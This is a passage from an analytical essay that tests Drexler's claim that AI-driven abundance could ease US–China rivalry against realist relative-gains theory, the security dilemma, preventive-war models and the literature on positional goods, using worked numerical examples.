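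Drexler also gives much more weight to what people expect. His argument requires leaders to foresee abundance, which Hume's does not. The post-war bargain is the nearest precedent, because unions gave up wages in return for growth that had not yet happened. But they could check every year whether the growth was arriving, and strike again if it was not. Drexler needs governments to act on a forecast of growth that no economy has ever achieved, possibly before they have seen any of it.

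## The view that states compete for relative power

Realists are international relations scholars who explain states' behavior mainly by states' need for power. They think a government could fully believe Drexler's forecast and still refuse a deal that would make it rich.

Realists start from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state that a former partner attacks can therefore rely only on its own strength and whatever allies it can find. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) set out the modern version of realism, argued that insecure states therefore have to ask "Who will gain more?" from a deal, and not just whether both sides will gain. If one side gets two-thirds of the proceeds, it may use the extra to weaken or destroy the other. Waltz thought this could block cooperation even when both sides stood to gain a great deal.

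Waltz expected states to want enough power to be safe. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that they can never know how much is enough, because a rival's intentions are hidden and may change. Great powers therefore look for chances to gain power at one another's expense. Mearsheimer called wealth and population "latent power", since a state can use them to build armies. He concluded that the United States had an interest in slower Chinese growth, even though Americans profited from trade with China.

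Some of the realists' opponents had hoped, as Drexler does, that growth would make shares matter less. In the 1960s the political scientist Ernst Haas wrote of Western Europe that "the argument is no longer over the slice of the pie" but increasingly over how to make the pie bigger. By the 1980s a more cautious group, including Robert Keohane, accepted that anarchy makes cooperation difficult but argued that international institutions could help by supplying information and making promises more credible. Joseph Grieco replied to both groups in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), and his reply became the centre of the debate over relative gains.

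### Grieco's formula

Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care above all about not falling behind. He argued that a state will refuse, leave or limit an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more, even if its own gains are large. He expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value of the deal to the state, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. If k is zero, only the state's own gain matters. If k is 1, each unit by which the partner's gain exceeds the state's cancels one unit of the state's own gain. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

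Grieco did not say how low U must fall before a state refuses a deal. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, assumes that it refuses when U is below zero. In his example, a state expects to gain 25 units while its partner gains 60. If k is 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and the state accepts. Lieshout points out that this contradicts Grieco's broader claim that a state turns down deals in which its partner gains more. In the formula, a state's own gain can be large enough to outweigh the gap in gains, as Drexler's argument requires.

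Suppose again that A and B hold half a unit each, that the total grows to 1,000, and that A takes 90 per cent of it. B gains 99.5 units and A gains 899.5, so the gap is 800. B's U is 99.5 − 800k, which is negative if k is above about 0.12. B would therefore refuse a deal that made it two hundred times richer, even if B weighted the gap only an eighth as heavily as its own gain.

With logarithmic utility, by contrast, B gains 5.30 and A gains 7.50, a gap of only 2.20. B refuses only if k is above about 2.4, which means it cares more than twice as much about the gap as about its own gain. The table gives the value of k above which B refuses a tenth of the total, for different amounts of growth.

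| Growth in the total | Gains counted in resources | Gains counted in logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.063 | 0.32 |
| Hundredfold | 0.119 | 1.36 |
| Thousandfold | 0.124 | 2.41 |
| Millionfold | 0.125 | 5.56 |

If gains are measured in resources, the gap grows along with B's gain. B gets a tenth of the total and trails by eight-tenths, so the limit on k never rises above one-eighth, however large the economy becomes. If gains are measured in logarithmic utility, the gap depends only on the nine-to-one ratio and stays at 2.20 while B's own gain keeps rising, so enough growth will outweigh any fixed sensitivity to the gap.

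Logarithmic utility suits private spending better than an arms contest, in which A's 900 units can buy nine times as many drones as B's 100. A ratio of nine to one may be no more dangerous in a rich world than in a poor one, and the logarithm reflects that. But the formula also counts B's comfort as making up for its military weakness, which assumes that B will keep what it gets. Realists doubt this, because B will lose the comfort too if A conquers it.

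Grieco's formula still allows a deal. If A and B split the total equally, there is no gap, so k makes no difference. Even with gains counted in resources, a state with a k of 1 would accept about a third of the total. A state that worries about relative gains therefore has its own reason to want the fairly equal division that Drexler recommends.

But the formula also rewards the side that gets ahead. If k is 1 for A, A values its lead as well as its wealth, so a 90 per cent share is worth 9.69 in logarithmic utility, while an equal share is still worth 6.91. If a failed grab would wreck the expansion, A needs only a 71 per cent chance of success to justify trying, down from 92 per cent.

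Lieshout also objects that Grieco leaves out what happens if a state refuses a deal. If a common enemy would otherwise destroy it, a state may join an alliance that benefits its partner far more. In the AI case, if A could achieve the whole thousandfold expansion alone, refusing would leave B with half a unit against A's 999.5. Accepting a tenth would leave B both richer and less far behind, so B should accept whatever the value of its k. Refusal makes sense only if it would stop or slow A, or if B has a good chance of getting more by racing.

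### When a gap becomes a threat

Grieco treated k as part of what a state wants. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) instead traces the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face. The states in its model want only to be as well off as possible, but a partner that has gained more may later attack. If states can use force without losing too much, falling behind now can mean losing wealth later, so they behave as if they cared about relative gains. If they would lose too much by fighting, they ignore the gap and cooperate.

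A simple example, much cruder than Powell's model, shows how the cost of war matters. Suppose state A has 900 units of resources and state B has 100, the winner of a war takes everything, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its resources. A would have about a 99 per cent chance of winning, so it could expect to hold about 988 units after a war, before subtracting the cost of fighting. If that cost is below about 88 units, A gains by attacking, and B has little more than a 1 per cent chance of keeping anything. If the cost is higher, A does better to leave B alone, and B keeps its 100 units. If the resources were split equally, neither side would gain by attacking, even if fighting cost very little.

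In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steven Miller draws on Powell to argue that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. In his view, a state's concern about relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are, so it needs explaining and cannot simply be assumed. He also points out a limit to the usual argument that states have reason to cooperate because they deal with each other many times. In his example, two players lose 1 each in a round when both cooperate and 5 each when both defect, so over three rounds each loses 3 if they always cooperate and 15 if they always defect. But if one player can eliminate the other in the first round, there are no later rounds to give them a reason to cooperate. A decisive advantage in AI could remove that reason in the same way.

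Nuclear weapons now make a war between the United States and China enormously destructive. By Powell's reasoning, neither country should give up much wealth just to hold the other back, unless AI again lets a state use force with little harm to itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, describes two ways this could happen. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps because AI had located every enemy submarine and mobile launcher or made missile defence reliable.

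Some analysts doubt that deterrence would fail. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other analysts think spies would soon steal the secrets behind any lead. If Fearon is right, a state could accept a smaller share of AI's wealth without risking its survival. The case for refusing a nine-to-one split therefore depends heavily on whether submarines could still avoid detection and missiles could still reach their targets.

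### More than two states

Drexler's model and Grieco's formula both involve two parties. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less as the number of competitors rises. Suppose a deal brings A 10 units and B 6. If they are the only two states, B falls 4 behind and, by Grieco's formula, refuses if its k is above 1.5. With a third state, C, that gains nothing, B still falls 4 behind A but moves 6 ahead of C. If B compares its gain with its rivals' average of 5, it is ahead by 1 and accepts at any k.

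Snidal's argument gives Drexler only limited support, because the AI race has two leading states and Snidal allowed that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate. But other countries can change the two leading states' incentives. If Europe, Japan and India would side with whichever power offered them a better share, the United States and China would have a reason to be generous, regardless of their relations with each other.

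Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the parties are not already in a prisoner's dilemma. The assurance game described earlier shows why it matters how much the parties care about relative gains. Mutual restraint gave A 4, while racing alone gave it 3 and left B with 1. If A also values its lead of 2, with weight k, racing alone is worth 3 + 2k. As long as k is below one half, A still prefers mutual restraint and the game remains an assurance game. Above one half, A prefers to race whatever B does. If B feels the same way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance would no longer be enough to stop the race.

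A realist might expect k to be especially high between these two countries. Lieshout argues that states are most sensitive to gaps when they are nearly equal in power and the future is hard to predict. A much stronger state has less to fear from a small rise in a weak neighbour's power, and the neighbour has good reason not to provoke it. Between near-equals, any gain by one may look like a threat to the other. He thinks institutions can gradually reduce this sensitivity, because states that have specialised within a successful arrangement come to care more about their own gains from it. But this requires stable expectations, which are harder to form when AI is progressing rapidly.

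### Wealth and defence

Drexler replies to the realists that a neighbour's wealth doesn't threaten a state that can defend itself. In the example of a war between A and B, a good defence would raise the cost of attack above 88 units or lower A's chance of winning. B could then accept a tenth of the total even if it cared only about safety. This puts Drexler closer to Powell than to Grieco, because he doesn't need to persuade governments to stop caring about relative power, as long as being richer gives a state no way to coerce others.

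The defence would have to work for a state with one-ninth of its rival's resources. Such a defence is harder to achieve with AI than with most sources of wealth, because the same machines can produce both prosperity and military power. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a country's influence used to rest on its wealth and population. They expect AI systems to do the work of a skilled labour force, so that power will depend on how capable those systems are and how many advanced chips a country has to run them. A could assign its extra chips to medicine one month and weapons research the next.

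B would also have to trust that its defence will keep working, but that defence may fail after a few more years of research, and A could afford a research effort nine times as large. Some writers, including Drexler, want developers to favour technologies that help defenders, but Rendall and colleagues say that whether and how AI can shift the balance towards defence needs more research. Until someone shows that a much poorer state can stay safe, a realist has good grounds for treating A's wealth as a danger.

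### American and Chinese policy on AI

Official statements about AI leadership may reflect a concern for rank, safety or income, which would lead to different policies. A government that wanted only income would sell a rival almost anything at the right price. One that wanted safety would withhold what the rival could use against it, but could accept equality if it was confident of its defences. A government that wanted rank for its own sake would try to stay ahead even of friendly countries.

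The United States has stated its aim in AI in terms of rank. An executive order of January 2025 committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A White House strategy published that July, *Winning the Race*, argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Here rank is mainly a means to income and safety. President Trump's more recent claim that "We are leading China, and all others" is harder to explain as a concern for safety, since most other countries pose no military threat to the United States. But politicians often boast this way, so the claim is weak evidence of what his government would give up to stay ahead.

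Policy on chips is better evidence, because selling them gives up some of the American lead and refusing to sell them gives up revenue. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The export controls that followed cost American companies sales to China, so the government was accepting an economic loss for a relative gain. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, provided that the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He seems to have chosen income over a larger lead. But some officials had also argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is a reason consistent with realism.

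Companies have their own reasons to talk about rivalry. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Slowing a rival is a purely relative gain for the United States, but it may benefit Meta commercially. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups that stood to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

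China has also stated ambitions about rank. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make the country a world-leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its statements in 2025 put more weight on income and independence. In April President Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and said the technology could be a public good for all humanity. In July Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August, concentrated on spreading AI through industry and public services, and aimed to have new AI devices and agents in use across more than 90 per cent of the economy and society by 2030.

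China could make these statements and still care about relative power. A country that is behind in chips gains from sharing, so a realist would expect it to praise cooperation. China's treatment of American chips also fits the realist view. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. To depend less on a rival, China was giving up computing power that its developers wanted. Adam Smith, generally a champion of free trade, also supported restricting it to protect industries a country needs for its defence.

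How much relative gains matter seems to vary with the circumstances in both countries, as Powell's account would suggest. The United States would be unlikely to sell advanced chips to China if its leaders thought a small lead in AI would soon decide who ruled the world. Rendall and colleagues suggest that many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. This is a problem for Drexler, who needs leaders to take transformative AI seriously before it arrives. Leaders who come to believe that AI could make everyone a thousand times richer may also conclude that it could make a rival's army unbeatable, which would give them more reason than they have today to worry about who gains more.

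## The view that fear drives states to fight even when all could be rich

A state may race or go to war even if it doesn't want to outrank anyone. It may want only to keep what it has, suspect that its rivals want the same, and still arm because it can't be sure. Scholars who stress fear doubt that the prospect of riches would make anyone feel safe, even if everything Drexler says about the value of wealth is true.

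### How states that want only safety end up arming

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this view in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He began with the stag hunt and argued that cooperation between states is even harder. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a peaceful neighbour may turn hostile. States that depend on foreign supplies may seize the sources to secure access in wartime, which helps explain Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

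States also face the security dilemma, because much of what protects one state endangers others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half right, because the Germans knew that the British navy threatened their colonies and trade.

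Jervis thought the dilemma depends most on how much a state would suffer if it were exploited. In the stag hunt, a starving hunter will chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Similarly, a state that expects one mistake to be fatal has to act at the first sign of danger, while states that could survive a betrayal can wait to see what others do.

Jervis's account supports Drexler in that larger gains from cooperation do help prevent war. But Jervis thought that for countries with large and varied economies, the gains from trade are rarely if ever enough to prevent it. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two fought. Large shared gains also give leverage to whichever side seems more willing to give them up. The French president Charles de Gaulle got his way in the European Common Market by threatening to break it up, and a government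 that clearly depended on its share of AI's wealth might face similar demands.

Leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, Soviet alarm was proof of Soviet guilt. Too much sympathy for a rival's fears can do as much harm. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances, and Jervis thinks the policy that followed helped destroy Europe.

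### Offence, defence and the difference between them

Two conditions determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether offence has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to hold one's own. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Together, these conditions produce four possible situations.

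| | Defence has the advantage | Offence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons are distinguishable** | States can protect themselves without threatening others. This is the safest case. | States can show peaceful aims by buying only defensive weapons, but an aggressor has a good chance of winning. |
| **Weapons look alike** | Arming alarms others, but they can restore their safety cheaply. | Every state has to prepare to attack in order to be safe. This is the most dangerous case. |

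The offence–defence balance affects arms races and crises differently. An arms race will tend to level off if a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on offence with less than a dollar of defence. In a crisis, a large advantage from striking first can lead to a war that neither side wanted.

Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the facts. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century had convinced European leaders that the attacker would win the next war too, so in 1914 each side feared letting the other move first. The war soon proved them wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known how strong defence was, their armies would have hurried to their own trenches. The navies already knew about mines, submarines and coastal forts, so they prepared to defend themselves.

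### Why a better deal may not hold

The security dilemma explains why states arm, but not why they fight instead of settling. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things both sides want, there is nearly always some division that both would prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to agree on one. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, because one side could later break the deal.

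Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) focused on the second reason. A large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if neither side is hiding anything, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use the strength it is about to gain.

Suppose state A is pulling ahead of state B in AI, and the two will share a future total of G. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, but a 10 per cent chance if it waits. War destroys 30 per cent of G, and the winner takes the rest.

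- Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.7G, or 0.35G, to B.
- Fighting later is worth 0.1 × 0.7G, or 0.07G.

Once A is strong, it need not offer B more than 7 per cent, because B could expect no more from a war. B foresees this, so it attacks now. A also expects only 0.35G from this war. A binding promise to give B any share between 35 and 65 per cent would leave both better off, but A cannot make one.

For a risk-neutral state, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, the size of G makes no difference to the choice. If G rises a thousandfold, the value of fighting and the value of waiting both rise a thousandfold, so fighting is still worth five times as much as waiting. Abundance therefore does not reduce such a state's motive for preventive war.

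Abundance may even make it harder for A to compensate B in advance. B loses 0.28G by waiting. If each state holds half a unit today and G will reach 1.5, B loses 0.42 units, which A could pay immediately from what it owns. If G will reach 1,000, B loses 280 units, and everything A owns today would cover less than a five-hundredth of that.

Risk aversion changes the numbers a great deal. Suppose B has logarithmic utility, and the loser of a war keeps the half unit it holds today while the winner takes everything else that survives. If the loser kept nothing, logarithmic utility would make defeat infinitely bad, and B would never fight. The table shows the guaranteed share of the total that B would value as highly as a war.

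| Growth in the total | Share worth as much to B as fighting now | Share worth as much to B as fighting later |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 18% | 6.5% |
| Hundredfold | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Thousandfold | 1.9% | 0.1% |

If B could count on 7 per cent, it would fight when the total was going to grow tenfold but wait when it was going to grow a hundredfold, with the switch at about seventyfold. This illustrates Drexler's argument, because a cautious state values a small but certain share of an enormous total more than an even chance of most of it.

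But A need not offer 7 per cent to a cautious state. After thousandfold growth, B's threat to fight later is worth only a thousandth of the total to B, and A can offer just that. B's chance of winning the same prize in a later war is one-fifth of its chance now. An offer that only matches B's future strength is therefore worth less to B than fighting now, however large the total is and however much B dislikes risk. Abundance does reduce the share A would have to promise, from 35 per cent to less than 2, but B still needs a reason to believe the promise.

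Waiting may not feel safe to B either. If its leaders expect A to overthrow them once it can, they may see war as the more cautious choice. Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but Jervis notes that Bismarck also said no government that thought war inevitable would let its enemy choose the moment.

### A hidden race for a decisive advantage

AI could shift power faster than ordinary economic growth does. Rendall and colleagues, citing Drexler, accept that it might bring enough growth to remove scarcity as a major source of conflict, but they worry more about the period before that. If AI speeds up its own development, one state could move very quickly from near-equality to a decisive advantage, and even the possibility of this could set off an arms race.

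Rivals would have trouble seeing this happen. A state can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems. Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Rendall and colleagues warn that with so much hidden, both sides could go to war expecting to win.

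They also expect a race to encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions. Officials who relied on such systems would have less time to catch a mistake and might trust the machine too much.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would start a preventive war. An attack might fail to destroy a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would be much greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war more easily during an AI race.

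Their doubts have some historical support, since fear of a rising power can prompt serious proposals for preventive war without causing one. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both rivals went on to build large arsenals.

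Drexler shares much of this fear. He writes that "the very prospect of gaining confidence in winning" could create an existential risk, because a state that expected to lose might do something desperate. For example, it might explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy data centres far inland without directly harming people, and the attacker might gamble that the response would be limited.

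### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of sabotage to stop any rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin by secretly degrading a training run, and could go as far as physically attacking data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the superpowers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

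In the example of A and B, successful sabotage would stop B's chance of winning from falling to 10 per cent, so B would have less need to start a war. The threat of sabotage might also persuade A to offer a better share. But B would have to discover the project in time and disable it without starting the war it wanted to avoid.

Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and point to several sceptics. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

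Timing seems to be the hardest problem with sabotaging a rival's AI project. Early in the project, a state may not know whether a large training run is meant for medicine or for weapons, and an attack would look like unprovoked aggression. By the time the evidence is clear, the leader may be too strong to stop. Sabotage therefore has to come first, unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack that everyone has seen. Sabotage would also destroy some of the computing power that was supposed to make both countries rich.

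### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

The preventive-war example treats war as a contest that one side wins. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have largely ended such contests between states that have them. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, such a country without a strong ally would have been almost helpless against a determined great power.

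Fearon concludes that even massive growth from AI would give a country no meaningful advantage in taking territory from a nuclear-armed rival. The poorer state could therefore accept an unequal division and still survive.

To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, or keep submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that were smuggled in or delivered by other routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries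 about American missile defences.

Fearon does not claim that AI would make nuclear powers safe. He compares their conflicts to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and that risk could become high in a conflict over a place like Taiwan. States that feared for their arsenals would also take countermeasures, and the resulting arms race could be dangerous. His argument offers little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons.

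Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can say what it could do. A threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine. They add that even unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis. Events in 1914 support this point, since the leaders who rushed to attack were wrong about the advantage of doing so.

### Drexler's reply

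Drexler does not want peace to depend on threats. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he uses Jervis's two variables to argue that AI could move the world from the most dangerous of the four situations to the safest, which he calls defensive stability.

The first part of the plan is to mass-produce defences. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler argues that if AI made it possible to build defences in enormous numbers, they could neutralise existing offensive weapons by quantity. Verification would keep states from building new offensive weapons to restore the balance. He considers it misleading to ask which technologies favour defence, because people who ask this assume that states deploy offensive and defensive systems on a similar scale. Drexler thinks the same productive capacity would supply both the defences and the wealth.

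The second part is structured transparency, which means revealing chosen facts while protecting secrets. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) describes how states could control what a monitoring system discloses. They could limit which questions inspectors ask and how many, delay the release of sensitive information, or require several parties to approve a deeper search. AI could study complete records inside a secure facility and pass on only the findings both sides had agreed to share.

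For example, A and B might agree not to build missiles with more than a certain range. An AI inspector that both had examined could read A's factory records and tell B only whether A was complying, without revealing designs or locations. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests using similar intermediaries in negotiations, so that parties could take account of facts they would never show each other.

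The United States and the Soviet Union used simpler versions. They allowed surveillance flights over military sites with restrictions on the cameras, let inspectors visit missile plants a limited number of times, and exposed the contents of their silos to satellites.

Drexler expects governments to keep competing for now. He proposes a "late pivot", in which they prepare plans for defensive stability while the race continues and adopt them when the dangers become too great to ignore. Arms companies and intelligence agencies would have plenty of work designing and building the new systems.

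If one government saw the benefits first, it could press the other to accept them. Drexler calls this coercive cooperation. He borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which is a promise to punish, and a warning, which describes what will happen anyway. The first government could warn that an uncontrolled race might destroy both countries. Drexler believes a well-informed rival would agree, because he thinks abundance makes victory worth little more than cooperation.

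He adds that a rival that understood the plan and still refused might have hostile intentions, so military preparations would be a natural response. This is close to Acheson's reasoning about NATO. But a state might also refuse because it distrusted the verification system or thought the other side had found a way around it. If the state making the offer mistook that fear for aggression, its offer would worsen the security dilemma it was meant to end.

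### Whether states can tell defence from offence

In the Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that outside observation alone is unlikely to show whether computing power is being used for civilian or military purposes. He is more hopeful about combining special hardware with checks on software. States might also account for how they used most of their chips, which would reduce "dark compute", the computing power whose use outsiders could not confirm. But past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, and AI may allow less time.

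Inspectors may need to know more than what each weapon is for. A missile shield, though defensive, can make it safer for its owner to strike first. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a country's forces could do together, including weapons whose software might change after the inspection.

A state may also fear that inspectors will learn how to defeat its defences. Drexler intends his limited disclosures to prevent this, but he admits that larger monitoring systems would be more complex, easier to attack and harder to trust. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports a more open plan by the AI Futures Project, under which countries would let each other see all their AI research. This would make breakthroughs harder to hide, but governments would have to give up secrets that Drexler's plan would let them keep.

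### Whether defence would win

Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence on land, because it would improve targeting and firepower, and attacking troops have to expose themselves to cross open ground. He is unsure about cyberattacks, since AI could help attackers break into systems and help defenders find them. He thinks both sides might hesitate to start a war if neither could trust its own systems.

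Drexler relies on a broader principle: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." Even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it began, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. Proper positioning would require monitors in every relevant laboratory, including a rival's, before an attack, and Drexler acknowledges that this level of intervention suggests a dystopia.

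Mass production alone does not help a poorer state, because a richer rival can mass-produce offensive weapons too. The poorer state becomes safe only if the richer state accepts limits on its offensive weapons and the poorer state can check that it is complying. Defensive stability between unequal states therefore depends on both technology and an agreement that the stronger state keeps after it has pulled ahead.

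### What protects states before the defences exist

Drexler expects secure software to be the first of the necessary technologies to arrive, followed by structured transparency and then a great increase in productive capacity. Large defensive deployments would come last because they need all the others. So states could gain the means to mass-produce weapons before they had defences against them.

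During that time they would have to rely on nuclear deterrence, early forms of verification and uncertainty about who would win a war. Drexler hopes the uncertainty will discourage gambles. But he grants that at some point it might become clear which side would dominate, and in the preventive-war example, that is when the weaker side has the most reason to attack.

Building the defences could create a similar danger. If A completed an effective shield first, B could no longer deter A with its nuclear weapons. To avoid this, the two sides would have to build at a similar pace and be able to check each other's progress.

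Jervis recommended dividing large transactions into small ones, so that a state cheated at one step loses little and the cheater gains little compared with what continued cooperation would bring. Drexler agrees that any realistic path would have to be incremental. This complicates his argument about abundance, which works only if leaders treat the whole expansion as a single choice. They would have to keep the full thousandfold expansion in mind while taking steps small enough that neither side ever had to rely on the other's good faith for its survival.

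## The view that people fight over things that cannot be multiplied

Several scholars think people fight hardest over goods that stay scarce however much an economy produces. Strong defences and reliable promises would not settle, for example, which country ranks first or who should rule Jerusalem.

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance*, published in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, that AI cannot end scarcity, and considers what this implies for AI risk. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* also predicts that scarcity will outlast material abundance. It gives the example of Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each store. The company's chief executive said that touches such as handwritten notes on cups had led more customers to stay.

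Drexler can accept that some things will stay scarce, because his argument needs a very large increase in output, not the end of scarcity. Some of these things, such as the services of baristas, would not cause wars. The objection has force only if people or states would fight for others.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A house by a quiet lake is no longer secluded once everyone can afford to build there, and a degree helps less in getting the best jobs once every applicant has one. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Economic growth can make the competition fiercer, because people who have met their material needs have more money left to spend on positional goods.

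One person's rise also pushes others down. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that this causes "large and tangible economic costs" as well as envy. For example, if some parents bid up the price of houses near good schools, others must pay more or accept a worse school. Frank proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges.

The concern for rank may be very old. Frank (2005) points out that some food was available even in the worst famines of early human societies, and that it went to people who had more than their neighbours. People who cared most about how their holdings compared with others' were therefore more likely to survive. If he is right, people could still care about rank after the shortages that produced this concern have ended.

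Sara Solnick and David Hemenway measured this desire in *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. One question asked respondents to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the second, they earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would earn half as much but more than other people.

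A rough calculation shows what these answers would mean for Drexler's model. Suppose a person values a doubling of income at 1, and a doubling of income relative to other people's at k. Moving from the $50,000 world to the $100,000 world doubles the person's income, but takes it from double what others earn to half, which is two halvings of relative income. The move is therefore worth 1 − 2k, and the person prefers the poorer world if k is above one half. This is the k in Grieco's formula when gains are measured in logarithmic utility.

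A party that cared only about its own wealth would gain 5.30 from a tenth of a thousandfold total. With k at one half, it gains 4.20, so it should still accept that share. But if a failed attempt to take nine-tenths would wreck the expansion, the attempt is now worthwhile at an 80 per cent chance of success, down from 92.

Drexler's point that people can have enough of many goods doesn't help here. If the value of extra wealth falls faster than the logarithm implies, with relative risk aversion of 1.4, the required chance is about 99 per cent when rank doesn't count. Adding the same concern for rank lowers it to about 67 per cent, because at that level of wealth a larger share brings almost no extra comfort but still brings just as big a lead over others.

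People care more about rank in some things than in others. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post summarizing several surveys, notes that Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about having longer vacations than others. In the pair's 2005 survey, health and safety were among the things in which rank mattered least. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the approach in France and found mostly similar results. This is encouraging for Drexler, since better medicine is among the most likely benefits of AI. But the respondents were private individuals making hypothetical choices, and governments may care about rank for other reasons.

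### Status as a motive for states

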